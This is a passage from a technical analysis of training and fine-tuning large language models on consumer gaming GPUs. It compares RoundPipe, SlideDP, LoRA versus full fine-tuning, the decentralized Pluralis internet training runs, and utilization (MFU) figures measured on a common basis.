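The three fully trained models here scaled nearly linearly, running 7.4 to 7.7 times as fast on eight cards as on one. The largest model ran only 3.8 times as fast, although the paper describes the scaling as nearly linear for every model.

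The speeds for fully trained models are surprisingly high. Qwen3-32B comes to about 130 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic per card. Recomputation adds as much as a third more, for a total of roughly 175, which is above the RTX 4090's rated 165 for 32-bit accumulation. The tests used FP16, so the cards may have used the faster 16-bit accumulation.

With the same software, the gaming cards reached 77% to 88% of the speed of eight A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links, on the three fully trained models in the table. They matched the A800s on the largest model. The gaming server cost $2.32 per hour, compared with $8.16 for the A800 server.

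### Training every weight of a 72-billion-parameter model

By September 2026, four RTX 4090s were enough to update all the weights of a model as large as Answer.AI's. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on a workstation with these cards and 1 TiB of main memory. Some of the same researchers had already built SlideFormer, which can fine-tune models with more than 120 billion parameters on one RTX 4090 (*An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, 2026).

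Moving from one card to several is difficult because the cards share main memory and a processor. If every card sends its gradients back to main memory, four cards produce four times the traffic. In SlideDP, the cards first sum their gradients for each layer and return only one copy. The processor then updates that layer while the cards continue the backward pass through earlier layers. Before a card uses a layer again, it waits for the update to finish, so SlideDP, unlike RoundPipe, never trains on old weights.

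The four cards together reached 240 TFLOP/s on the 72-billion-parameter model, or about 550 tokens per second. That is 36% utilization, compared with 65% to 71% for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The master weights and optimizer state alone take up about 860 GB of main memory, so the model barely fits. Yang and colleagues checked that the method trains correctly by comparing it with standard software for 200 updates of a 14-billion-parameter model on H100s. The losses differed by less than 0.001. They did not publish a finished 72-billion-parameter model trained on the gaming cards.

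### Why "train at home" misleads

A footnote in Answer.AI's announcement explains that "training" can mean either pretraining or fine-tuning, a difference that readers who saw only the headline could easily miss. Two days later, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the system was for fine-tuning an existing model, and not necessarily for training one from scratch (Willison, 2024).

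Nearly everything that a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B can do, it could already do when Meta released it. Meta had pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens in its data centres, which by the usual formula took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Fine-tuning runs vary widely in size. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* describes a recent run in which a company that sells training and computing services taught a 9-billion-parameter model three tasks with 62.7 million tokens. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on the same amount of text would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with LoRA, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹ if every weight were trained. Pretraining Llama 2 70B took about 48,000 times as much arithmetic as the LoRA run would, and 32,000 times as much as full fine-tuning would. Answer.AI's speed test used about a millionth as much text as Meta used for pretraining.

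The table applies the measured speeds to both amounts of text. Alibaba used about 18 trillion tokens to pretrain Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3.

| Model and training | RTX 4090s | Time for 62.7 million tokens | Time for the original pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, QLoRA | 2 | 1.5 days | 130 years |
| Qwen2.5-72B, all weights | 4 | 1.3 days | 1,000 years |
| Qwen3-32B, all weights | 8 | 3.2 hours | 210 years |
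| Qwen3-235B, LoRA | 8 | 9.6 hours | 630 years |

The QLoRA and LoRA times in the last column are too low, because pretraining updates every weight and needs more arithmetic per token.

RoundPipe and SlideDP update every weight, so either could in principle pretrain a model, but it would take too long. The PyTorch team pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in about 50 days, using 128 A100s that processed about 40 billion tokens per day. Eight RTX 4090s running RoundPipe would need 2.6 years to process the same number of tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model.

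### How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

Whether LoRA can replace full fine-tuning depends mostly on how much the model has to learn. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each update) separately in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of updates. On larger datasets, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning once the adapter reached its capacity, which happened sooner at low ranks.

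Earlier work suggests that LoRA does worst when the task resembles pretraining. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, whether trained on instructions or on large amounts of ordinary text. Rank 256 closed the gap for instructions but not for ordinary text. Accounting for 90% of the weight change from full fine-tuning required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

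Thinking Machines cites two figures that give a rough estimate of an adapter's capacity. Neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains about one bit of new information per token. The 830 million adapter parameters in the Llama 2 example could then hold the information in about 1.7 billion tokens. The storage figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so the practical limit may be lower. But at Answer.AI's speed, two RTX 4090s would need 41 days to process 1.7 billion tokens once, so on a machine this small, training time is usually a tighter limit than adapter capacity.

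Some of the reported gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning are due to poor settings. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, and that adapters should cover all the layers, whereas the original LoRA paper recommended only the attention layers. Fireworks AI tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with a puzzle based on chip design, in which a single broken rule makes an answer invalid. At first, LoRA gave valid answers 76% of the time, compared with 83% for full fine-tuning. With a higher learning rate, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, and on a new set of puzzles it scored 81.7%, compared with 80.3% for full fine-tuning.

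In a harder test, where the model had to learn three tasks within the training budget normally used for one, full fine-tuning still led the best LoRA run by 4.3 percentage points, even after Fireworks AI had tuned LoRA's settings and increased its rank. That result comes from a single run of each method.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also produce different models when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), when models are fine-tuned on instructions, LoRA keeps them closer to what they learned in pretraining, while full fine-tuning fits the new examples more closely.

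### What fine-tuning can add

LoRA adapters can teach a model things that were not in its original training text, as well as change its manner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes LoRA as adjusting how a model combines its existing knowledge without changing what it knows, which is a useful first approximation. However, Fireworks AI invented a small programming language and trained the same 9-billion-parameter model to execute programs in it, listing every intermediate result. On programs of up to eight instructions, at least 99% of the model's listings were exactly right at every LoRA rank tested, including rank 1.

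The skill was narrow, and accuracy dropped on longer programs that used positions absent from the training data. Training on more varied examples helped, but using a larger adapter did not. The model also relied on existing abilities, such as following steps in order and doing arithmetic. Still, the result shows that a very small adapter can add a well-defined new skill to a capable model.

For a state that wants a model for a particular purpose, the ability to fine-tune a large model on gaming cards may matter more than the ability to pretrain one. If another developer has published the weights of a strong model, the state can start from those, and fine-tuning them may take a few days on a few gaming cards. Reinforcement learning, which can require much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, also works with LoRA. However, the 2024 method would need more hardware for the largest models.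 Thinking Machines says the leading models have a trillion parameters or more, and a trillion parameters take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each, which exceeds the combined memory of twenty 24 GB cards. A server like RoundPipe's has enough main memory for them, but the desktop computer in Answer.AI's headline does not.

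## Public training runs over the internet

Volunteers have also trained language models on cards in many places, connected only by the internet. This could matter for a treaty, because cards that train together would no longer have to be in one building. Pluralis Research, a company that develops this kind of training, has organised three public runs that anyone with a suitable card could apply to join.

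| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The last column uses the usual formula. The dates and most of the token counts come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which lists 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on that run, gives 500 billion.

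Training Pluralis-8B took about one and a half times as much arithmetic as training Puro-2B on its local cluster of gaming cards, but the hardware figures in the Pluralis-8B paper show that gaming cards did only a small part of that model's training.

### Why ordinary training software fails on home connections

Pluralis-8B accepted internet connections as slow as 200 megabits per second. That is 25 megabytes per second, about 1/2,500 of what an RTX 5090's PCIe link can carry in one direction.

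Pipeline parallelism is too slow over the internet, even though it needs little communication by the standards of a cluster. Pluralis-8B represents each token as 5,120 numbers and trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the activations for one sequence take up 84 MB in 32-bit numbers. Sending them to the next stage would take 3.4 seconds, while a participant's card needs only about 0.3 seconds to compute its part. Data parallelism would be even slower, because the gradients for 8.6 billion parameters take up 17 GB in BF16. An all-reduce would send about twice that amount over each participant's connection, taking 23 minutes for every update.

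Participants also come and go, which faster connections would not fix. Ordinary training software fixes the list of cards at the start. If one card disappears during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit runs out, and then the whole job stops and must restart from its last saved copy. Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. Pluralis-8B had only about 60 outside nodes at a time, and one left about every 80 minutes. Ordinary software also gives every card the same amount of work, so everyone would have to wait for the slowest participant.

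### One stage per participant

Pluralis' training system, Agora, uses pipeline parallelism so that no participant has to hold the whole model. The company divided Pluralis-8B's 32 layers into seven stages. The first stage had six layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers. The five middle stages had four layers each, and the last had six layers and the output layer. Each node was a single card that held one stage, and several nodes held copies of the same stage.

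Separate programs called trainers, which needed no graphics card, moved the text through the pipeline. A trainer sent a sequence to a node in the first stage, received the activations, passed them to a node in the second stage, and so on through the last stage. It then sent the gradients back along the same route. The trainer kept the input to every stage, so a node could discard a sequence immediately after processing it and recompute the activations when the backward pass arrived. About 745 trainers worked in parallel, each handling one sequence at a time.

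The trainers also measured how quickly each node returned its results and sent more work to the faster ones. If a node stopped responding, they avoided it for a while and used another copy of the same stage.

### Compressing the activations

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token. Normally, a layer can change all 5,120 of these numbers independently. Agora restricts the matrices that produce the layers' outputs to the form

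W = ZUᵀ

where U has 5,120 rows and about 51 columns. Every layer has its own Z, but all layers share the same U. Whatever a layer adds is therefore a combination of the same 51 directions, and so is the sum of what any number of layers have added. The sender transmits 51 coordinates per token, and the receiver multiplies them by Uᵀ to recover all 5,120 numbers. Part of each token's starting value lies outside the 51 directions, but both nodes know that part already, so the sender subtracts it and the receiver adds it back.

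This makes the activations for one sequence 100 times smaller, down from 84 MB to 0.84 MB, and they take about 0.03 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The gradients sent back shrink by the same factor.

The receiver recovers the activations exactly, because the restriction is part of the model. But the restriction also leaves the model with only 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an ordinary model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company found in earlier research that such models perform about as well as ordinary ones of similar size.

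### Averaging a twentieth of the weights

The copies of each stage also have to stay in agreement. In Node0, the company compressed the gradients 64-fold and had the nodes exchange them before every update. The exchange often failed, and Snewin reports that some nodes averaged their gradients with only 10% of the others in their stage.

For Pluralis-8B, the company stopped exchanging gradients. Each node updated its copy using only the text it had processed. Every 20 updates, the nodes in a stage averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so each weight was averaged once every 400 updates. This works because weights change slowly, so their average is still nearly right a few minutes later, whereas a gradient is useful only for the update it belongs to.

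A node in a middle stage had to send about 1.45 gigabits per round, which takes about seven seconds at 200 megabits per second. At roughly 50 seconds per update, rounds were about 17 minutes apart. The card kept training during the exchange. When the average arrived, the node added to its current weights the difference between the average and the weights it had sent. Replacing its weights with the average would have erased the updates made in the meantime.

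The copies differed slightly between rounds, so the backward pass for a sequence had to return to the node that had done the forward pass. Avraham and colleagues tried sending it to any available copy instead, using a model with 1 billion parameters, and the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 updates.

In tests of failed exchanges, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the nodes completed each round, and recovered once the failing nodes were gone. In the public run, a node therefore shut itself down if it failed two out of three rounds.

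A new node downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date. For the next 400 updates, it only received averaged weights. For another 100, it processed text to fill its optimizer state, but its work did not yet count. At 50 seconds per update, the node took about seven hours to start contributing.

### Forty days of training

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. For the first 5,000 of its 60,000 updates, it used only the company's own nodes, eight for each stage. Outside contributors could then join the five middle stages, up to a limit of 60 nodes at once. The run reached that limit within two days and stayed there. In total, 330 outside nodes took part. Some left and came back, so there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Of the 612 computers that asked to join, about a third got in at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

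The usual formula gives the total arithmetic:

6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

Avraham and colleagues report a measured total of 3.08 × 10²². Attention accounts for part of the difference.

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second once the contributors had joined, and averaged about 145,000 over all 40 days. Speed dropped once when a middle stage lost many nodes and again when too few trainers were running. The 64 RTX 4090s in the MEPipe test processed about 165,000 tokens per second with a slightly smaller model, but only for a few minutes.

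Card utilization varied considerably between stages. The figures below are for updates 20,000 to 30,000, when the run was fastest. The last row is each stage's peak speed multiplied by its utilization.

| | First stage | Five middle stages | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company nodes | 8 | 4 per stage | 16 |
| Contributor nodes | 0 | about 12 per stage | 0 |
| Combined peak speed (TFLOP/s) | 4,030 | 27,658 | 8,061 |
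| Median wait for data (milliseconds) | 19 | 128–150 | 23 |
| Median computing time (milliseconds) | 293 | 255–306 | 501 |
| MFU | 38.9% | 18.6–22.4% | 36.0% |
| Share of the arithmetic | 16% | 56% | 29% |

The middle stages had the lowest utilization, partly because their nodes waited longer for data and processed only about one sequence at a time, compared with nearly three in the other stages. Pluralis also left some capacity unused on purpose, keeping more nodes in the middle stages than they needed so that the run would not slow down when nodes left. The last stage, which ran only on the company's cards, limited the speed of the whole run.

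Figures for overall utilization range from about 20% to 24%. Avraham and colleagues report 24.2% for the same 10,000 updates, while the usual formula gives 22%. Pluralis's public dashboard showed 20.5% early in the run.

Avraham and colleagues also express efficiency as the number of tokens processed per trillion operations the cards could have performed at peak speed. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2, which is 63% of the figure for a Llama model of similar size on H100s. That H100 baseline is fairly low, however. Pluralis reports 6.74 tokens on eight H100s, which by the usual formula is only 32% utilization. Other teams have reached about 70% on single servers and small clusters of gaming cards.

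### Loss against a centralized reference

The training loss of Pluralis-8B fell to 2.41 by the end of the run. Avraham and colleagues compared this run with a reference run that used the same data, restricted layers and sparse averaging, but on a dedicated cluster where all the cards were identical and no exchange failed. The reference run's loss was slightly lower, but the two curves stayed close. Around update 40,000, many contributors left at once and the loss of Pluralis-8B rose, then recovered within a few thousand updates.

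The comparison is good evidence that slow connections, mixed hardware and participants constantly leaving did little harm. It cannot show how much the restricted layers and sparse averaging hurt training, because the reference run used them too. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 updates, less than halfway through the public run.

Avraham and colleagues judged Pluralis-8B by its loss alone because they wanted to test the system, not produce a strong model. They planned to lower the learning rate over 154,900 updates, enough to cover all 1.3 trillion tokens of their dataset, but stopped after 60,000, when the rate was still fairly high. A model usually improves noticeably as the learning rate approaches zero, so Pluralis-8B is probably weaker than a finished model trained on the same amount of text.

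### Who supplied the compute

Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55% were RTX 4090s or 5090s, so Avraham and colleagues' description of the nodes as predominantly consumer GPUs is only narrowly true by number of nodes. The rest were professional cards, with L40S cards making up 22% of the nodes and RTX 6000 Adas and RTX PRO 6000s the other 23%. During the run, gaming cards fell from about 49% of connected contributors in late May to 40% in late June, as the RTX 4090's share dropped from 32% to 9%.

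The 330 nodes do not include the company's own, which did most of the work. The paper does not name the company's cards, but they can be identified as RTX PRO 6000s from their peak speed. Eight nodes in the first stage had a combined peak of 4,030 TFLOP/s and 16 nodes in the last stage had 8,061. Both work out to 504 per node, which is the peak speed of that card.

If the company's 20 nodes in the middle stages used the same card, its 44 cards supplied 56% of the peak computing power. The contributors' 60 nodes then supplied the remaining 17,600 TFLOP/s, an average of 293 each. The cards reported for late May had an average peak of about 297 TFLOP/s, so the assumption is very probably right.

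| Source | Approximate number of cards | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis, RTX PRO 6000s | 44 | 22,200 | 56% |
| Contributors, professional cards | 31 | 12,300 | 31% |
| Contributors, gaming cards | 29 | 5,300 | 13% |

By late June, the gaming cards' share had fallen to about 11%.

The gaming cards' share of the work was probably a little smaller than their share of the pool. At 170,000 tokens per second, each stage had to process about 2,500 sequences per minute. Contributors averaged about 80 per minute, so the 12 in each middle stage processed about 960, or roughly 40%, and the four company cards processed the rest. The middle stages did 56% of all the arithmetic, so contributors did about 22% of the total. Gaming cards were at most half of the contributors and were slower than the others, so they did roughly a tenth of the work. The average of 80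 counts short-lived and long-lived nodes equally, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. But even if every node in a middle stage had done the same amount of work, the gaming cards' share would have been only about a fifth.

A tenth of the run is about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixth of what the RTX 5090s performed for Puro-2B.

In a snapshot of the dashboard, Pluralis's share of the computing power is even larger, at 92%. The snapshot dates from early in the run, when only 61 nodes were connected and the loss was still 2.92, so the figure is too high for the run as a whole. At that point, with almost no outside help, the run was already processing 122,000 tokens per second, 72% of its later speed.

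The run also depended on the company's nodes. Only they held the first and last stages and averaged the weights, because Avraham and colleagues did not want an unreliable contributor to disrupt a round. They acknowledge that the run was not decentralized in this respect. According to Pluralis' *Overview*, one aim of Agora is for training to be able to continue if a government suddenly cuts off access to cloud GPUs. Pluralis-8B did not test this, because its first and last stages ran on cloud machines.

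Many of the contributors' machines were probably not home computers either. Pluralis' *Requirements* refer anyone without a suitable machine to cloud providers that rent them. The median contributor node had 504 GB of main memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second, which is typical of a server and very unusual for a gaming PC. All nodes had to be in or near North America to keep delays below 80 milliseconds.

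In the paper's smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues tested uneven speeds, departures and failed exchanges on a 1-billion-parameter model. Every node was an L40S, so these experiments add no evidence about gaming cards.

### Node0 and Pluralis-13B

Node0 relied much more on ordinary participants. Snewin reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards took part over just over three weeks, many on connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The run had 303 active participants, and its loss fell to 2.75, tracking a centralized baseline.

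But the run was very slow. It processed 36.6 billion tokens in three weeks, or about 20,000 per second. In the LLMQ tests, four RTX 4090s in a single machine reached 16,500 per second with a model of nearly the same size. Most of the 1,700 cards cannot have done much, because only 78 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ operations each. One RTX 4090 at half its peak speed performs that many in about three and a half hours.

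Pluralis-8B improved on Node0 partly because it used sparse averaging instead of gradient exchange. Faster software and the company's 44 professional cards also helped. All three changed together, so the two runs do not show how much each contributed.

In Pluralis-8B, delay mattered more than bandwidth, which was no longer the main limit. Above the minimum of 200 megabits per second, contributors with faster connections processed no more text than the others. The nodes with the shortest delays processed 98 batches per minute and those with the longest processed 58, partly because slower cards were more common among the distant nodes. Each step through the pipeline involved two trips over the internet, because every set of activations had to travel from a node to a trainer and then on to the next node.

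Pluralis-13B tested a remedy that removes the need for trainers. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, nodes send activations directly to the next stage, and the nodes in the first stage supply the text themselves. A central server also replaced the shared directory that nodes had used to find one another. In Pluralis-8B, the participants' own machines stored that directory, and look-ups on the company's nodes took nine to ten times as long once outsiders had joined. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter, and Pluralis describes the run as a test of the new design.

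Avraham and colleagues argue that training over the internet becomes easier as models grow, because wider layers need less bandwidth per operation, as they do inside a cluster. The number of nodes that can work on one stage is a harder limit. Pluralis could have sped up the run by adding cards to the last stage, but decided against it because more copies would have drifted further apart, slowing the model's learning. A shortage of volunteers did not keep the run small. The company rejected 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because the run was full, although a few dozen computers sent most of those requests. Using many more cards would therefore require more stages, each of which adds a delay. It would also require protection against sabotage, which Pluralis lists as future work.

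### Larger runs on data-centre accelerators

The largest models trained over the internet provide very little evidence about gaming cards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that people use the term "decentralized training" for runs on volunteers' computers, but also for a run that a large company splits among its own data centres. The term specifies where the chips are but not what kind they are.

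*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 18 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Anyone could join without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 data-centre accelerators. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, although Llama did better on several other tests.

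INTELLECT-1, an earlier run, used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues report that it ran on up to 112 H100s in 14 servers.

Both runs needed such hardware because of how they divided the work. In Covenant-72B, each participant trained a complete copy of the model for 30 updates, then sent the others only the largest 1.6% of its weight changes, each rounded to 2 bits, and carried the rest over to the next round. This compressed the exchange more than 146-fold, but every participant still had to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state for 72 billion parameters takes up 1,150 GB, while eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB in total.

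A machine with enough main memory could hold the rest there, as SlideDP does, but training would be far too slow. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. SlideDP reached 550 tokens per second with a model of this size on four RTX 4090s. At that speed, one round would take six hours, and the run's more than 3,600 rounds would take about two and a half years.

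## Sizes and utilization rates on a common basis

Published utilization rates for gaming cards range from 24%, for a run over the internet, to more than 80%, for small models on a single card. These rates are not all comparable, because research teams count useful arithmetic differently and divide it by different peak speeds. The choice of peak speed alone can change the result by a factor of two.

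### Two peaks for one card

The MEPipe speed test is the clearest example. Sun and colleagues calculated 35% utilization for the 13-billion-parameter model from the RTX 4090's peak with 16-bit accumulation, although their runs accumulated in 32 bits so that the models would learn normally. With the matching peak, the figure doubles:

116 ÷ 330 = 35%

116 ÷ 165.2 = 70%

The A100s in the same study reached 221 TFLOP/s. An A100 has the same peak of 312 TFLOP/s for both kinds of accumulation, so its utilization was 71%. Both kinds of card were about equally busy, although comparing 35% with 71% would suggest that the gaming cards spent most of their time waiting. An RTX 4090 has 53% of an A100's usable peak and achieved 52% of its throughput, so its deficit comes almost entirely from the lower peak. Idle time matters more for the 34-billion-parameter model, which barely fit in memory. On that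 model, the RTX 4090s reached 61% utilization and the A100s 69%.

The low peak also makes high utilization easier to reach. If an RTX 4090 could accumulate in 32 bits at full speed and every other delay stayed the same, each update would take about 65% as long. The card would then reach about 178 TFLOP/s, but its utilization would fall to 54%.

*Asuka-FM* (2026) uses the lower peak for the same card. It reports training an image generator on one RTX 4090 at 84.2 TFLOP/s, or 51% utilization, which implies a peak of 165 TFLOP/s. Utilization would be 26% with the peak MEPipe uses. The paper also reports 44.4 TFLOP/s, or 26.9% utilization, on an A40, an older data-centre card. This again implies a peak of 165 TFLOP/s, although Nvidia rates the A40 at about 150.

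### Runs that mix number formats

It is harder to choose the peak speed for calculating utilization in FP8 runs, because part of the arithmetic still runs in BF16 at half the speed. Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025) write in *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency* that MFU has no commonly adopted definition for such runs, and their employer, the cloud company Lambda, reports TFLOP/s instead.

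Luo et al. and Schultheis and Alistarh both weight peak throughput by the share of work done in each format. For Puro-2B, this gives a combined peak of 327 TFLOP/s, with utilization of 73% on 24 cards and 59% on 96.

LLMQ's results show why a run can get faster while its utilization falls. The figures below give the seconds per thousand tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090.

| | BF16 | FP8 |
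|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible time for the arithmetic | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Actual time | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MFU | 71% | 61% |

FP8 nearly halves the shortest possible computing time, but the time spent moving data and updating the weights hardly changes. FP8 also adds work, such as converting and rearranging the numbers. Because the total time is shorter, these tasks take up a larger share of it.

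Another convention divides each run's computing speed by the chip's BF16 peak, whatever number format the run used. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for training in 4-bit numbers, and explains that the result measures effective speed, not how fully the chip's 4-bit circuits are occupied. On this basis, Puro-2B reached 114% on 24 cards and 92% on 96, which is useful for comparing speeds but does not show how much capacity was left unused.

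Even the peak rates for data-centre accelerators are not strictly equivalent. Luo and colleagues note that chips of the H100's generation accumulate FP8 products with only about 22 effective bits, rather than the nominal 32.

### What counts as useful arithmetic

The teams exclude repeated work from MFU, so a card that recomputes all its activations cannot exceed about 75%, even at peak speed. LLMQ recomputed every layer in the BF16 test above. Counting that repeated work, it ran the card at more than 90% of peak, so almost no further gain was possible without more memory. MEPipe reached nearly the same MFU without recomputation and lost the remaining 30% to idle time and inefficient operations.

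Confusing MFU with other measures of utilization can more than double the apparent rate. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues report an MFU of 24.2% but a "GPU utilization" of 54.4%, which is the share of time the cards were active at all. Counting the recomputed forward passes would raise the 24.2% figure to about 32%.

Teams also differ in how they count attention operations. Because no token depends on later ones, about half of the pairs of tokens in a sequence need no computation. MEPipe's 116 TFLOP/s matches its published update time if every pair is counted, while Puro-2B's 238 TFLOP/s matches if only half are. By Puro-2B's method, MEPipe would fall to 109 TFLOP/s and 66% utilization, and the A100s beside it to 67%. The effect grows with sequence length. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*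 gives 57.9 billion operations per token, 20% more than a count of six operations per parameter.

### The runs side by side

The table puts utilization rates on a common basis by correcting the denominator, which causes the largest errors. The corrected denominator is the peak arithmetic rate without sparsity and with 32-bit accumulation, weighted by the number formats used. The useful arithmetic, per second and in total, is each team's own count or, where a team published none, six operations per parameter per token. A dash means that a figure does not apply or that no published value is available, and a question mark means that the figure cannot be recovered.

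| Run | Date | Cards | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Total FLOP | Useful TFLOP/s per card | MFU as published | MFU on common basis | Model finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merak | 2022 | 8 RTX 3090s | 2.5 | – | – | 15 | – | 21% | No |
| MEPipe | Mar 2025 | 64 RTX 4090s | 13 | – | – | 116 | 35% | 70% | No |
| MEPipe | Mar 2025 | 64 RTX 4090s | 34 | – | – | 102 | – | 61% | No |
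| MEPipe's comparison | Mar 2025 | 32 A100s | 13 | – | – | 221 | – | 71% | No |
| Node0 | Sept 2025 | Over 1,700, mixed | 7.5 | 36.6 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | ? | – | ? | Lightly trained |
| LLMQ | Dec 2025 | 4 RTX 4090s | 1.5 | 30 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 160 | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| LLMQ | Dec 2025 | 4 RTX 4090s | 32 | – | – | 163 | 51% | 51% | No |
| RoundPipe | Apr 2026 | 8 RTX 4090s | 32 | – | – | 130 | – | ? | No |
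| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | About 104, mixed | 8.6 | 500 | 3.1 × 10²² | 92 | 24% | 24% | Stopped early |
| Puro-2B, phase 1 | Aug 2026 | 24 RTX 5090s | 2 | 439 | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 238 | 73% | 73% | Continued in phase 2 |
| Puro-2B, phase 2 | Aug 2026 | 96 RTX 5090s | 2 | 960 | 1.2 × 10²² | 192 | – | 59% | Yes |
| Pluralis-13B | Sept 2026 | ? | 13 | 62.4 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | ? | – | ? | Lightly trained |

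RoundPipe's utilization is 79% if its tests used 32-bit accumulation and 39% if they used 16-bit, but nobody has published which they used. The lower figure is more likely, because at 79% the extra work of recomputation would have pushed the cards above their rated peak.

### Model size, cluster size and link speed

The largest model timed on gaming cards has 235 billion parameters, but RoundPipe trained only small LoRA adapters for it. The largest model trained with all its weights updated has 72 billion parameters, and SlideDP fine-tuned it on four cards. The largest model in a multi-server pretraining test is MEPipe's, with 34 billion parameters. The largest model whose pretraining was completed on a local cluster of gaming cards is Puro-2B, which is one-seventeenth the size of MEPipe's. The second phase of Puro-2B's training used 96 gaming cards, the most in any one local cluster.

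Pluralis-8B is larger than Puro-2B and required more computation to train. However, professional cards did most of that computation, and the run stopped before its planned end.

Utilization tends to fall as a model approaches the limits of memory. In LLMQ's BF16 tests on four RTX 4090s, it fell from 75% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 32 billion. SlideDP reached only 36% at 72 billion, where the training state nearly filled the workstation's main memory. Utilization is also lower for very small models, because the card spends a larger share of its time on work other than matrix products. In LLMQ's FP8 tests, it was lower at 0.5 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

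Utilization depends less on the number of cards than on how much work each card has between exchanges. MEPipe's 64 cards were about as busy as a single card in LLMQ's tests, because each had enough text to process. When Puro-2B spread a fixed batch over four times as many cards, its utilization fell from 73% to 59%. MEPipe's imitations of 1,024 and 2,048 cards had utilization rates of about 64% and 54% on the common basis. Summing gradients over the test cluster's slow network could reduce the rate for 2,048 cards to about 43%.

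Link speed clearly affects utilization, but software can offset much of the effect or make it worse. Four RTX 4090s trained LLMQ's 14-billion-parameter model in FP8 at about 30% utilization with Nvidia's standard communication library, and at 54% over the same links with the developers' own transfer routines. Pluralis-8B's internet connections could be thousands of times slower than a link inside a server, yet its middle stages reached about 20%. Compressing the activations a hundredfold made that possible but restricted the model.

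### Data-centre runs for comparison

Lowman and colleagues put typical utilization for large training runs at 35% to 45%. They cite Meta's Llama 3 405B, at 38% to 43%, and two older systems that reached 46% and 47%. The midpoint of their typical range, 40%, is a reasonable reference value for a large model that uses all of its weights for every token.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens at a Swiss supercomputing centre. Training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million hours on chips of the H100's generation, an average of 312 TFLOP/s per chip, or 32% of peak. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five small Romanian models trained on only four H100s. Training them took a total of 9.06 × 10²¹ operations and 5,682 card-hours, which is 45% of peak.

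In November, the American company Reflection reported a lower figure in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining on B300s, one of Nvidia's newest accelerators, ran at 21% of the BF16 peak. Beam has about 500 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, which reduces arithmetic but requires more communication and so usually lowers utilization. Even so, 21% of a B300's peak is roughly 500 TFLOP/s, more than four times what each RTX 4090 achieved in MEPipe.

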